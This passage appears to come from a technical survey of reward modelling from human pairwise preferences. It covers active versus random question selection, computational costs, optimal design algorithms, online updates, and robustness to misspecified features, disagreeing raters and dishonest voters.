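Random sampling needs no plan or feature vectors before the questions go out, and it keeps the answers independent. It is hard to improve on when the candidate pairs cover the feature space fairly evenly. In the example, ordering A and B takes only 8% more choices with all six pairs drawn equally often than with the D-optimal plan.

Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random and active selection in online DPO, a method that trains a language model directly on preferences between its own latest responses. Their active method picked the prompts with the most varied responses, then the pairs with the largest estimated score difference. They tested four models with up to 7 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and used other AI models to choose between the responses. Compared with random selection,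 active selection did not consistently increase how often the trained model's responses beat the starting model's, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

Active selection did prevent some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for harmlessness, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 10 or 12 points with two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy barely changed. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

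These results are only indirect evidence against the methods in this section. Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, which favours wide margins and does not use the Fisher information, whereas Zhao and Jun favour pairs that are still undecided. Computing time also matters less when each answer comes from a paid expert. But the experiments involve features that change during training, which optimal design does not handle well. Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that these designs often rely on local approximations to the reward model.

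Random pairs also make it easier to notice when the model is wrong. If readers compare only A/C and B/D, two weights can match the two observed proportions exactly, unless one is unanimous, so the data can never show that the model is wrong. Random sampling would also include A/B and D/C, which should have the same odds if the two features capture everything that readers care about. A developer can get some of the benefits of both approaches by following an optimal plan for most questions and drawing the rest at random.

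## What the computation costs

The procedure needs computing time to obtain features, fit the weights, rank the responses and plan the questions. The table counts a multiplication and the addition that usually follows it as one operation. Its example is a reward model with 8 billion parameters and 4,096 features, like Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. A developer fits the model to n = 100,000 choices and uses it to rank m = 100 new responses.

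| Task | Formula | Operations in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the compared responses | 2n × parameters × tokens | 800,000 trillion |
| One Newton step of the fit | nd² + d³ | 1.7 trillion |
| One gradient step of the fit | 2nd | 820 million |
| Features of the new responses | m × parameters × tokens | 400 trillion |
| Scores of the new responses | md | 410,000 |
| Sorting the scores | m·log₂m | 660 |

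### Fitting the weights

With zᵢ again the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's, Newton's method repeats the update

θ ← θ + (Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ (1 − pᵢ)zᵢ.

The matrix is the Fisher information at the current weights, and the last sum is the gradient. Statisticians also call the method iteratively reweighted least squares, because each step solves a least-squares problem in which comparison i has weight pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Building the matrix takes nd² operations, and solving the equations takes about d³. Gradient ascent doesn't need the matrix. It changes the weights by a fixed multiple of the gradient, so each step takes only one pass through the data to compute the probabilities and another to add up the gradient.

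Newton's method makes up for some of this by taking fewer steps. Suppose five people compare A with C in the running example and four choose A, so the best accuracy weight is 0.6931. Starting from zero, Newton's method reaches 0.6000, 0.6885 and 0.6931 in three steps. Gradient ascent with a step size of 0.2 takes about ten steps to get as close.

Gradient ascent needs more steps when the choices cover some directions poorly. If the likelihood curves 49 times less in one direction than in another, each gradient step removes only about 2% of the error in the weak direction, and reducing that error a thousandfold takes about 335 steps. With 4,096 features, gradient ascent is still faster, because one Newton step takes as long as about 2,100 gradient steps. Newton's method is usually the better choice with a few dozen features, and it also suits very uneven data, where gradient ascent might need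 millions of steps.

Neither method converges if the choices are separated. When every choice for a pair favors the same response, each Newton step adds about 1 to the fitted score difference.

### Features, scores and sorting

All of this takes much less computation than producing the features. A language model performs roughly one operation per parameter for each token it reads. If a prompt and response together have 500 tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 4 trillion operations to produce one feature vector, more than twice as many as a Newton step on all 100,000 choices. At 10 trillion operations a second, the Newton step takes 0.2 seconds, and computing the features of the 200,000 compared responses takes 22 hours. The developer needs to compute the features only once if they stay fixed. Storing the 100,000 feature differences takes 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

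When ranking 100 new responses, computing the features takes about 40 seconds, and scoring and sorting take almost no time. Standard errors take more computation than scores because each one involves the d × d matrix Ĥ⁻¹. Calculating zᵀĤ⁻¹z separately for all 4,950 pairs takes 83 billion operations. Multiplying each of the 100 feature vectors by Ĥ⁻¹ first and then combining the results takes only 1.7 billion.

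### Sorting by asking people again

A developer could also sort responses without features or weights, by asking people to judge each pair that a sorting algorithm compares. Merge sort, which sorts each half of a list and then merges the halves, compares at most 573 of the 4,950 possible pairs for 100 responses. But a single answer is unreliable, so people must judge each compared pair repeatedly.

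*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop asking people to compare two language models. Each answer is a choice between the two models' responses to one prompt. The rule keeps a running total for each model, starting at 1. Each answer multiplies the chosen model's total by 2ν and the other model's total by 2(1 − ν), where ν is an estimate, from earlier answers, of how often people choose the better model. The comparison ends when either total reaches 1/α.

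If a model is not the better one, each answer multiplies its total by at most 1 on average. A standard result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α to α. The developer can therefore check after every answer without raising the risk of error. For small α, the average number of answers is about

log(1/α) / [log 2 + μ·log μ + (1 − μ)·log(1 − μ)],

where μ is the probability that people choose the better item. With α = 0.05, this is about 9 answers for A and C in the running example, 99 for A and B, and 9,600 for the near-tied responses F and B. If the developer knew the margin between A and B in advance, a fixed sample of about 46 would be enough.

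Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed in two further ways. First, they ask more often about prompts on which people are likely to agree, and correct the totals for this uneven sampling. Suppose there are two equally important prompts, and people choose the better model 90% of the time on one and 60% on the other. Their formula shows that the best choice of prompts lowers the average number of answers from 23 to 21. In tests where another language model predicted people's preferences, this method needed fewer answers than choosing prompts at random in 57% to 59% of trials.

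The sort can also allow a higher error rate for pairs that are nearly tied, since they take many answers to settle and putting them in the wrong order does little harm. If the error rates of all candidate pairs add up to at most δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the final order is the one the sort would produce with error-free comparisons. The expected number of answers is at most the number of comparisons the sort requests, which is of order m·log m for merge sort on m responses, times the largest expected number of answers for any one comparison.

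The method was tested on recorded choices from three datasets. The table shows what share of the choices quicksort used at each error rate and how well the resulting ranking agreed with people's choices. A random order would score 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Choices used | Agreement, quicksort | Agreement, Bradley-Terry fit to all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
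| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

With the same error rate for every pair, quicksort used 15.0%, 29.7% and 11.5% of the choices. These savings are large, but the experiments did not include a Bradley-Terry fit to an equally small sample, which might have done as well. They also used an error rate of 5% per comparison, which gives no useful guarantee for the whole order because merge sort can request 213 comparisons for 46 models.

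The stopping rule, the sorting and the varying error rates also apply to single responses, but the choice of prompts does not, because two fixed responses to one prompt allow only one question. Sorting the four responses of the running example requires comparing at least A with B, B with D, and D with C, since only a direct comparison can establish the order of neighbours. Merge sort makes at most five comparisons here, so an error rate of 2% for each gives a 90% chance of a correct order. At that error rate, the three necessary comparisons alone take about 293 answers, while the regression needs about 70. The difference arises partly because the margins are unknown and partly because the regression combines answers about different pairs.

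The difference grows with the number of prompts. For 10,000 prompts with four such responses each, the sort would need about 3 million answers, and a new response would need more comparisons, while the regression can apply the same weights to every prompt. Sorting doesn't assume that the features capture everything readers care about, so it may make sense for a short list of important responses.

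### Planning which groups to show

Finding an optimal plan is easy when there are few candidate questions. Mukherjee and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and found that its running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of questions. (Rounding the shares up to whole numbers of questions can add one question for each nonzero share.)

If people rank groups of responses, however, the number of candidate groups grows rapidly with group size. From 100 responses, a developer can form 4,950 pairs, 75,287,520 groups of five, or about 17 trillion groups of ten. The plan needs a share for each group, although most shares will be zero.

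The Frank-Wolfe method suits this problem because it changes the plan by one group at a time. Let A be the matrix whose columns are the feature differences of a group's pairs, so that the group contributes AAᵀ to W. Starting from any plan with an invertible W, the method repeats four steps:

1. For each group, add up zᵀW⁻¹z over its pairs. This is the rate at which log det W rises as the group's share grows.
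2. Pick the group with the largest total.
3. Find the share α for that group that maximizes log det((1 − α)W + αAAᵀ).
4. Multiply all existing shares by 1 − α and add α to the chosen group's share.

In the running example, suppose the initial plan gives equal shares to all six pairs. A/C and B/D tie for the largest value, so the method can start with A/C, for which the best α is 1/4. The next step picks B/D with α = 1/3, and later steps alternate between the two. The determinant of W rises from 1.78 to 2, 2.67, 3 and 3.2 over the first four steps, and after k steps it is 4k/(k + 1). The maximum is 4, so log det W falls short of its best value by about 1/k. Progress is slow because the method never removes a pair, so the four pairs that the optimal plan omits still have a combined share of 1/(k + 1) after k steps.

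A developer can tell when to stop without knowing the optimum. Because log det is concave, subtracting d from the largest total in step 1 gives an upper bound on the shortfall. In the example, that bound is 2/k.

The first step takes the most computation. With 100 features and groups of five, calculating ten values of zᵀW⁻¹z separately for each of the 75 million groups would take 7.5 trillion operations. Thekumparampil and colleagues instead calculate the value for each of the 4,950 pairs once and store it, which takes 50 million operations. Each group then needs only ten additions, or 753 million in total. Groups of ten would still need about 780 trillion additions.

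Their randomized version, DopeWolfe, therefore draws R groups at random at every step and picks the best of those. With R = 100,000 groups of five, the additions fall from 753 million to 1 million, so the work on the pairs now takes most of the time. (Multiplying each response's features by W⁻¹ first, as with the standard errors above, would reduce that work to about 2 million operations.)

DopeWolfe also speeds up the other steps. A group of five has r = 10 pairs, so AAᵀ has rank at most 10, and

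det((1 − α)W + αAAᵀ) = (1 − α)^d · det W · det(I + α/(1 − α)·AᵀW⁻¹A).

The last determinant is of a 10 × 10 matrix, so testing a value of α does not require a d × d determinant. A golden-section search finds the best α, narrowing its range by a factor of 1.6 with each test. A similar identity updates W⁻¹ in about r³ + rd² operations instead of d³. The program stores only the nonzero shares, and each step adds at most one nonzero share.

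Thekumparampil and colleagues prove that log det W comes within ε of its maximum after a number of steps proportional to

max(1, number of groups/R)/ε.

An ε of 0.1 means the determinant is at least 90% of the best possible. The plain method needs a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, and with R = 100,000 and groups of five, the guarantee allows the randomized version 753 times as many. In the worst case, randomization therefore saves no work on the groups. The proof is pessimistic because it assumes a step makes no progress unless the random sample contains the best group. A sample of 100,000 nearly always contains a group from the best 0.01%, which should be almost as good, and the experiments showed no such slowdown.

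DopeWolfe took 1,647 seconds to run 1,000 steps on a machine with 128 virtual processors. The test used one question from BEIR-COVID, a dataset of questions about COVID-19. The question had 100 answers, which form 161,700 groups of three. About 100 steps, or 165 seconds, usually gave similar results. A rival method that clusters the groups took 37 to 3,397 seconds, depending on a distance setting, and trying all six settings took 4,927 seconds.

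The test was easier than one with 100 independent features. Each feature is the product of one of ten numbers describing the question and one of ten describing the answer, so for a single question the features vary in at most ten directions. This makes W singular, which violates a condition of the theorem, so the program adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to make W invertible. With 4,096 independent features, W would need at least 1,024 groups of five answers to be invertible, because the differences between answers in each group span at most four directions.

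### Updating the weights after every choice

Adaptive methods such as APO need new weights after each answer. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same pattern in online training, where each round collects a preference between two of the current model's responses, adds it to the dataset and refits the reward model to all the data. According to *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a refit to t choices usually takes about log t gradient steps, each over all t choices. Refitting after each of 100,000 choices would therefore take about 50,000 times as much computation as fitting once at the end.

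Li and colleagues replace the refit with an update that uses only the latest choice. It keeps the current weights θ and a d × d matrix Q, which summarizes the information from all earlier choices and starts as λ times the identity. Let z be the feature difference of the new pair, with y = 1 if the person chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability of y = 1 under the current weights. The update is

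θ_new = θ + η(y − p)·Q⁻¹z / (1 + η·p(1 − p)·zᵀQ⁻¹z),

where η is a step size. If the new weights are longer than the limit R, the algorithm moves them to the nearest permitted point, with distance measured by Q plus the new choice's term. It then adds p′(1 − p′)zzᵀ to Q, where p′ is the probability under the new weights, and discards the choice.

The update resembles a Newton step that replaces the likelihood of the earlier choices with a quadratic function. If η = λ = 1 and five readers in a row choose A over C, the accuracy weight goes from 0 to 0.50, 0.71, 0.84, 0.93 and 1.00, while an exact ridge fit with λ = 1 gives 1.06. Unlike the exact fit, the update's result can depend on the order of the answers.

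The time per choice grows with the number of features, d, but not with the number of past choices. Because each choice changes Q by a single product zzᵀ, a standard formula updates Q⁻¹ in about d² operations, or 17 million with 4,096 features. Over 100,000 choices this is 1.7 trillion operations, about the same as one Newton step on the full dataset. Shortening weights that exceed R takes more work. *Generalized Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which studies a closely related update, gives the order as d³. Q takes up 67 megabytes at four bytes per number, which is less than the stored feature differences once there are more than 4,096 choices.

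### What the shortcut does to the error bound

Li and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error after every choice t satisfies

‖θ − θ*‖_Q ≤ C·√d·(log(t/δ))²,

where C depends on L and R. Since Q already includes the factors p(1 − p), converting this to the measure used by Zhu and colleagues introduces only 1/√γ, whereas their bound has 1/γ. The one-pass method therefore has a better guarantee than the older one for a full refit. This doesn't mean that its estimates are better. Zhang and colleagues point out that newer proofs also remove this dependence from the bound for maximum likelihood, so the improvement comes from the analysis and not from discarding the data. Their own bound for the one-pass update replaces the squared logarithm with the square root of a logarithm.

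However, the constants are large. For the running example with R = 1.12, the theorem of Li and colleagues requires η = 3.8 and λ = 10,300. The Fisher information from 400 choices is only 84 for accuracy and 157 for brevity, so Q barely changes and the weights stay close to zero, reaching about (0.05, 0.03) on average instead of (1, 0.5). Those weights still put the four responses in the right order, but the predicted probabilities are all close to one half.

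Zhang and colleagues state every constant in their bound, so we can calculate how many choices it needs to guarantee the order of A and B. In the example, it needs about 74,000 for 90% confidence. The older bound needs about 10,500 with the same limit of 2.24 on score differences, and in reality about 50 are enough. The new bound is better when the limit is much higher, because its radius grows polynomially with the limit while 1/γ grows exponentially.

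Li and colleagues tested their method on UltraFeedback with 4,096 features from each of two language models. Each method could use 6,400 choices, selected either at random or by a rule that favours uncertain pairs. The table shows training time and accuracy on held-out choices.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, random pairs | 69.5% (4,876 s) | 67.4% (4,653 s) |
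| Maximum likelihood, selected pairs | 69.8% (4,982 s) | 67.3% (4,701 s) |
| One-pass, random pairs | 69.0% (1,456 s) | 66.8% (1,312 s) |
| One-pass, selected pairs | 70.4% (1,489 s) | 67.1% (1,325 s) |

The one-pass method took less than a third as long. With random pairs, it was about half a percentage point less accurate for both Llama and Qwen, which is within the reported margins of error. Selecting pairs clearly helped the method for Llama but helped only slightly for Qwen.

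These experiments do not test the exact update described in the theorem. To avoid storing Q, Li and colleagues approximated its effect with the curvature of the latest loss plus a damping term that grows over time. They also replaced the search for the most uncertain pair with a simpler rule that picks the responses with the highest and lowest fitted scores.

The update formula would account for almost none of the measured time. At 17 million operations each, 6,400 updates would take about 0.01 seconds on a processor that performs 10 trillion operations a second. Running the language model probably took most of the time. If a developer stores the features, even a full refit to 100,000 choices takes about 10 billion operations, roughly a thousandth of the work of computing features for the next pair. The one-pass update is therefore most useful where memory is scarce, such as on the small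 devices Li and colleagues mention, or where the developer cannot keep the earlier choices.

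## When features or people do not fit the model

The bounds, plans and algorithms described so far assume that people choose according to the logistic preference model. But people also respond to things the features leave out, their errors may not be logistic, they differ from one another, and a few may answer dishonestly.

### What the fit converges to

If people choose the first response of a pair with true probability q, and the fitted model gives that choice probability p, the expected loss per answer is −q·log p − (1 − q)·log(1 − p). This equals a term that does not depend on the weights plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and fitted probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that, with unlimited answers, the fit returns the version of the model closest to the true choice probabilities, where each pair counts in proportion to how often people see it. That version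 is the true one if the model is correct; otherwise, some error remains however many answers are collected.

They checked this on two sets of simulated choice probabilities with the same closest scores. One set followed the model and the other did not. They trained a small neural network on between 128 and 131,072 choices from each set, and the fitted scores approached the same target both times. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the data that followed the model, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points on the data that did not.

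Pukdee and colleagues also describe a type of dataset that fits the model exactly if each response's score can be set freely. In these datasets, the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt come independently from two separate sources. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the "chosen" source to its probability under the "rejected" source. The model may not fit when the two responses depend on each other, such as when a writer edits the rejected response to produce the chosen one, but it still fits if the dependent pairs have the same choice probabilities as independent ones.

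### Features that nobody recorded

In the running example, suppose that B used bold text whenever people compared it with D, and that bold text adds 1.2 points to a response's score for readers. People then choose between B and D as if the score difference were 2.2 instead of 1. A model fitted to the A/C and B/D choices using only accuracy and brevity gives brevity a weight of 1.1 instead of 0.5. It ranks four new responses with the same features as A, B, C and D but no bold text in the order B, A, C, D, when the correct order is A, B, D, C. More choices of the same kind only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong order.

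A missing feature does less harm if it is unrelated to the recorded ones. Suppose the model omits bold text, which is worth one point and appears in one randomly chosen response of each pair. The bold text then acts as extra noise. With unlimited answers, the weights shrink from (1, 0.5) to (0.84, 0.40), but their ratio barely changes.

Presentation does go along with real votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a government site where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They gave each of 116 models its own score and added weights for features of the answers. The weight on bold text depended heavily on what else they recorded:

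| Other features in the fit | Change in the odds of winning per standard deviation of bold text |
|---|---|
| None | +27.0% |
| Headers, lists, emoji and code blocks | +19.0% |
| Those four, length and language features | +11.0% |

The last row uses about 127,000 votes with complete measurements. Variety of vocabulary had a larger association, +16.8%, in the full fit. Adjusting for all these features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten ranks. The model gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48 places, while GPT-5.3 rose 43. Predictive accuracy can look stable even when the ranking changes a lot. Adding length and language to the formatting features raised the share of votes that the fit classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%.

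A developer who records which responses use bold text can set that feature's weight to zero when ranking, but this helps only if bold text adds nothing to an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues could not tell whether formatting sways readers or accompanies better answers, because no experiment varied the formatting while holding the content fixed. After they adjusted for formatting, the ranking agreed slightly less with each of the seven capability benchmarks they checked, although every difference was within the margin of error. They recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side.

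### Features that the model learns

In most reward models, a neural network learns the features from the choices instead of having them picked by hand. The likelihood is then not concave in all the fitted parameters, so a local maximum may not be the global one. The matrix W, on which most of the error bounds depend, also changes during training.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, prove a convergence rate for an intermediate case. The d features stay fixed, but the score can be any smooth function of them, which a second neural network learns. Leaving out logarithms, their bound on the divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities falls in proportion to

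n^(−(1+α)s/((1+α)s + d)),

where s measures the smoothness of the true score function and α, between 0 and 1, is larger when lopsided pairs are rarer. With s = 2 and α = 1, the exponent is −4/(4 + d). For two features the bound falls like n^(−2/3), which is not much slower than the 1/n of a linear score. For 4,096 features, halving it would take about 10³⁰⁸ times as many choices. The theorem must cover every smooth function, while real scores may depend on only a few combinations of features, so networks can do far better than this. But the theorem cannot explain why they do. It also assumes that training nearly reaches the best possible fit.

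Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities. If it puts every pair in the right order, a property they call order consistency, its scores are an increasing function of the true ones, and best-of-N sampling returns the same response. Order consistency is not enough for training with a KL penalty, where stretching the gaps between high scores changes the result even if the order stays the same. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, shows that once the developer has fixed how far the model may move from its reference, the harmless changes are adding a constant to all scores for a prompt and multiplying every score by the same positive number.

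Sun and colleagues' guarantee for order consistency is weak. It is based on how often the model agrees with people's noisy choices, and it ensures that more than half of all pairs are in the right order only if the model disagrees with fewer than one choice in 64. Even perfect scores would disagree with more choices than that on data like InstructGPT's, where, by the earlier estimate, people pick the worse response 16% of the time. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. A model can put a pair in the wrong order only if it disagrees with the person or the person was wrong, so its error rate is at most the sum of those two rates. For perfect scores on such data, this bound is 32%.

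Since only order matters on this view, Sun and colleagues also try an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a single response won its comparison, and they use the log-odds of winning as the score. This can give the wrong order when some responses face stronger opponents than others. Suppose 45% of the questions in the running example compare A with B, 45% compare D with C, and 10% compare B with D. B then wins 44% of its comparisons and D wins 56%, so a flexible classifier puts D above B, although people choose B over D 73% of the time. A logistic regression on feature differences gets the order right. If opponents are drawn at random from one common pool, win rates rise with scores, so the classifier also gets the order right.

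Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 runs, using fixed features from a small language model and replacing human judges with a stronger reward model. They scored each method by the quality of the response it picked from 500. The classifiers generally did better when around 30% or more of the simulated answers were wrong, while the logistic preference model did better when fewer than 10% were wrong. The 16% estimated for InstructGPT lies between these ranges.

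In tests with a simulated judge, comparing responses to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt. The gain was largest when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality, as often happens when one language model writes both. This is consistent with the theory, because similar responses tend to have small feature differences, so comparing them yields little Fisher information. But the simulated judge had a score for every response and could compare any two. Real readers may have no settled opinion about whether a good poem is better than a good recipe, and their answers may depend on which prompt they find more interesting.

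### When the noise is not logistic

The errors in people's impressions might follow a distribution other than the one the model assumes. People would then choose the first response with probability F(θ*·z) for some unknown increasing curve F. Normal errors hardly change the fit. For example, if the difference between two errors is normal with a standard deviation of 1.7, fitting the model to unlimited answers about A/C and B/D gives weights of (1.00, 0.48).

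The damage can be larger if people sometimes answer without reading. Suppose they flip a coin on one question in five. Even an obvious winner then gets only 90% of the votes, so the logistic fit underestimates large score differences more than small ones. With the pairs A/C and B/D, the weights become (0.71, 0.39) and the ranking doesn't change. If the developer instead uses pairs that differ by six points of accuracy and pairs that differ by one point of brevity, the weights become (0.36, 0.40) and the fit ranks B above A.

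Li and Duan (1989), in *Regression Analysis Under Link Violation*, give conditions under which a wrong curve changes the length of the weight vector but not its direction, so the ranking is still correct with enough data. The loss must be convex in the score difference, and its expected value must have a proper minimum. The feature differences z must also satisfy a linearity condition, which requires that, for any weights b, the average of b·z over all pairs with the same value of θ*·z is a linear function of that value.

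The main step of the proof compares pairs with the same true score difference θ*·z. These pairs have equal choice probabilities, but their score differences b·z under the candidate weights vary. Because the loss is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing b·z by its average over these pairs cannot raise the expected loss. This average is a multiple of θ*·z because of the linearity condition and because listing the two responses in random order makes the mean of z zero. So some multiple of θ* fits at least as well as b.

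The linearity condition holds when z has an elliptical distribution, such as the normal. It fails in the coin-flip example, where every comparison changes only one feature by a fixed amount. If the two feature differences had been normal, with standard deviations of 6 and 1, the same careless readers would have produced weights in exactly the right direction. Duan and Li (1991), in *Slicing Regression*, studied a related method that does not assume any curve, and found that its bias is small when the distribution is nearly elliptical. Optimal designs can increase the bias because they concentrate on a few extreme pairs.

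With elliptical features, the usual test of whether a score difference is zero also remains valid in large samples if the test statistic is rescaled. An analyst can then still tell which pairs have a clear order, but not how large the score differences are.

Another remedy is to estimate the curve along with the scores. Kallus proposes three methods of this kind, which train a language model directly on preferences. For each candidate set of scores, one method finds the increasing curve that makes the observed choices most probable, then keeps the candidate with the highest likelihood. It converges to the right policy, but Kallus proves no rate and warns that the loss can be too rough to optimize well. Kallus proves rates for the other two, which are based on smoothing and on ranking. All three need varied comparisons. If the curve is unknown, the proportions for A/C and B/D imply only that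 2θ₁ > 2θ₂ > 0, which is enough to establish the order A, B, D, C. The pairs with six points of accuracy and one of brevity imply only that 6θ₁ > θ₂ > 0, which does not determine the order of A and B.

Direct comparisons work under even weaker assumptions. If the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every response, people choose the better of two responses more than half the time, whatever the shape of the choice-probability curve. In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) use this to rank a fixed list of responses without features. They assume that the logarithm of the error density is concave, as it is for normal, logistic and Gumbel errors, and that the developer knows an upper limit V on the error variance. They accept a ranking if it misorders only responses whose scores differ by less than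 ε.

Under these assumptions, people prefer the better of two responses with a score difference of ε or more with probability at least

½ + ½·min(2/3, ε/√(6V)).

People repeatedly rank the whole list, and the method stops once it has estimated every pairwise probability precisely enough to detect such a preference. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of rankings needed grows like V/ε² when ε is small, and no method can do better in the worst case. If people name only their favourite, the number also depends on how often the least popular response wins, because there is little data for placing a response near the bottom when it seldom wins.

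Not knowing the curve or the features greatly increases the amount of data required. With the true variance of the Gumbel errors, ε = 0.5 and a 10% chance of failure, the stopping rule requires about 10,200 full rankings of the four responses in the running example, while the logistic regression requires about 70 choices.

### When people follow rules instead of weights

People often simplify a decision before making it. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, studied choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, some participants said they cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many, and others simply counted the features that favoured each patient.

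A threshold of this kind can make the fitted ranking wrong with no sign of the error in the data. Suppose readers give a response two points if it has any accuracy at all, and half a point for each point of brevity. Their scores are 3 for B, 2.5 for A, 2 for D and 0.5 for C. The score difference is 2 for A/C and 1 for B/D, as in the original example. The fit to these two pairs therefore returns the weights (1, 0.5) and ranks A first, although 62% of readers would choose B over A. Asking readers to compare A and B would reveal the error.

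Counting favourable features can even produce cyclic preferences. Take three responses with features X = (3, 2, 1), Y = (2, 1, 3) and Z = (1, 3, 2). A reader who picks whichever response is better on more features always chooses X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The three feature differences add up to zero, so the gradient of the likelihood is zero when all the weights are zero. The best fit therefore gives X, Y and Z equal scores and predicts a 50% chance for each choice, although the reader's choices are perfectly predictable. No other scores would reproduce the cycle. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment (2026)* describes an alternative that drops scores and treats training as a game between two players, each trying to produce the response that people prefer.

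Cousins and colleagues work out which assumptions lead to the logistic preference model. Suppose that the order of presentation does not matter, that the choice probabilities for the pairs A/B and B/D determine the one for A/D through a continuous rule, and that every probability between 0 and 1 occurs for some pair. The choice probability must then be an increasing function of a difference in scores. If the effect of changing two features together also follows from the effects of changing each alone, the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. The logistic preference model also assumes that each of these functions is linear, and Luce's axiom makes the increasing function logistic.

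Their own method keeps the sum but lets each function be any increasing curve, which can also depend on one other feature. They fitted it separately to each person and measured how many held-out choices it predicted:

| Data | Logistic regression | Flexible curves |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, 15 people | 90% | 90% |
| Study Two, 40 people | 89% | 90% |
| Five simulated people who follow rules | 85% | 89% |

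For real people, the flexible curves showed thresholds but hardly improved the predictions. A weighted sum apparently approximates many such rules well on the pairs these studies used, but it may not work on very different pairs. A developer can also keep ordinary logistic regression and add a feature such as "has any dependents". This increases d, so the model needs more choices to learn from.

### When people disagree with one another

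A single weight vector cannot represent a population whose members want different things. Suppose every reader follows the logistic preference model exactly, but 40% care only about accuracy, with weights (3, 0), and 60% care only about brevity, with weights (0, 1). The table shows the weights that a single fit approaches as the number of answers grows, for three ways of choosing the pairs.

| Pairs that people see | Fitted weights | Order |
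|---|---|---|
| A/C and B/D | (0.42, 0.49) | B, A, C, D |
| A/B and A/D | (0.84, 0.67) | A, B, D, C |
| All six equally often | (0.63, 0.56) | A, B, D, C |

The ranking depends on which pairs people compare because the logistic curve flattens at both ends. Readers who care about accuracy choose A over C almost every time, so A's share of those votes reflects how many such readers there are but not how strongly they prefer A. Between A and B, their strong preference for A outweighs the majority's weaker preference for B, and A wins 54% of the votes.

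Either order is defensible, because 60% of readers prefer B to A but the average weights, (1.2, 0.6), put A first. A developer must decide whether to rank by majority preference or by average strength of preference, and more data can't settle that question. When the model is fitted, the choice of pairs implicitly determines which order results.

A developer can detect the problem by comparing how likely a cycle of preferences is with how likely its reverse is. Under the logistic preference model, if a different person judges each pair, the cycle A over B, B over D, D over A is exactly as likely as its reverse. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) uses this property to prove that a mixture of groups need not follow the model. In the mixed population above, the two cycles have probabilities of 0.071 and 0.102, so the model does not fit.

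Single choices are not enough to separate the groups. If A wins 75% of the votes against C, everyone may be choosing A three times out of four, or half of the readers may always choose A while the rest choose at random. The survey reports a result by Qin and co-workers that identifying the hidden types requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. Answers from the same person to several questions would also help, if the dataset records who gave them.

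*MiCRo* (2025) replaces the single scoring function with a mixture of several, weighted according to the prompt. The French votes suggest that preferences do vary with the situation. When the model was fitted to single topics, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning for questions about politics but only 15% higher odds for questions about education, though the estimates for smaller topics had wide margins of error. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives every person a separate weight vector on shared features and studies whether one model can infer a new person's weights from a few of that person's choices.

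These remedies divide the data. Fitting five groups requires five times as many weights, and each group's weights are about as uncertain as if they were estimated from a fifth of the choices. A single person may answer so few questions that the choices are separated, so the estimate depends mainly on what the developer assumes about people in general. For language models trained directly on preferences, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that with more than three types of user, any loss that reliably leads to the optimal policy must discard every sample on which the types disagree.

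### When some answers are dishonest

Corrupted answers do less harm when they are random than when they are targeted. If one answer in ten is reversed at random, the choice probabilities are the same as when readers flip a coin for one question in five, so the results for a wrong noise curve apply. In the running example, attackers who want B to beat A can target the comparison between A and C by always voting for C. Once they supply 17% of the answers about A and C, the fitted accuracy weight drops below the brevity weight, and B moves into first place.

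*CURATRON* (Nguyen, Naresh and Tulabandhula, 2024) tries to find and remove such answers. Its method ranks m fixed responses without using any features. It starts from an m × m table of the log-odds that people choose each response over each other response. If every response has a score, each entry is the difference between two scores, and the table has rank 2. A few corrupted entries stand out because they break this pattern. Robust principal component analysis splits the table into a low-rank part, which gives the ranking, and a sparse part, which identifies the corrupted comparisons.

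Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order is at most ε. Each pair needs a number of answers proportional to m²·log²m/ε. There are about m² pairs, so the total computing time is of order m⁴·log²m/ε. Most of that time is spent counting answers, so the human effort grows just as fast.

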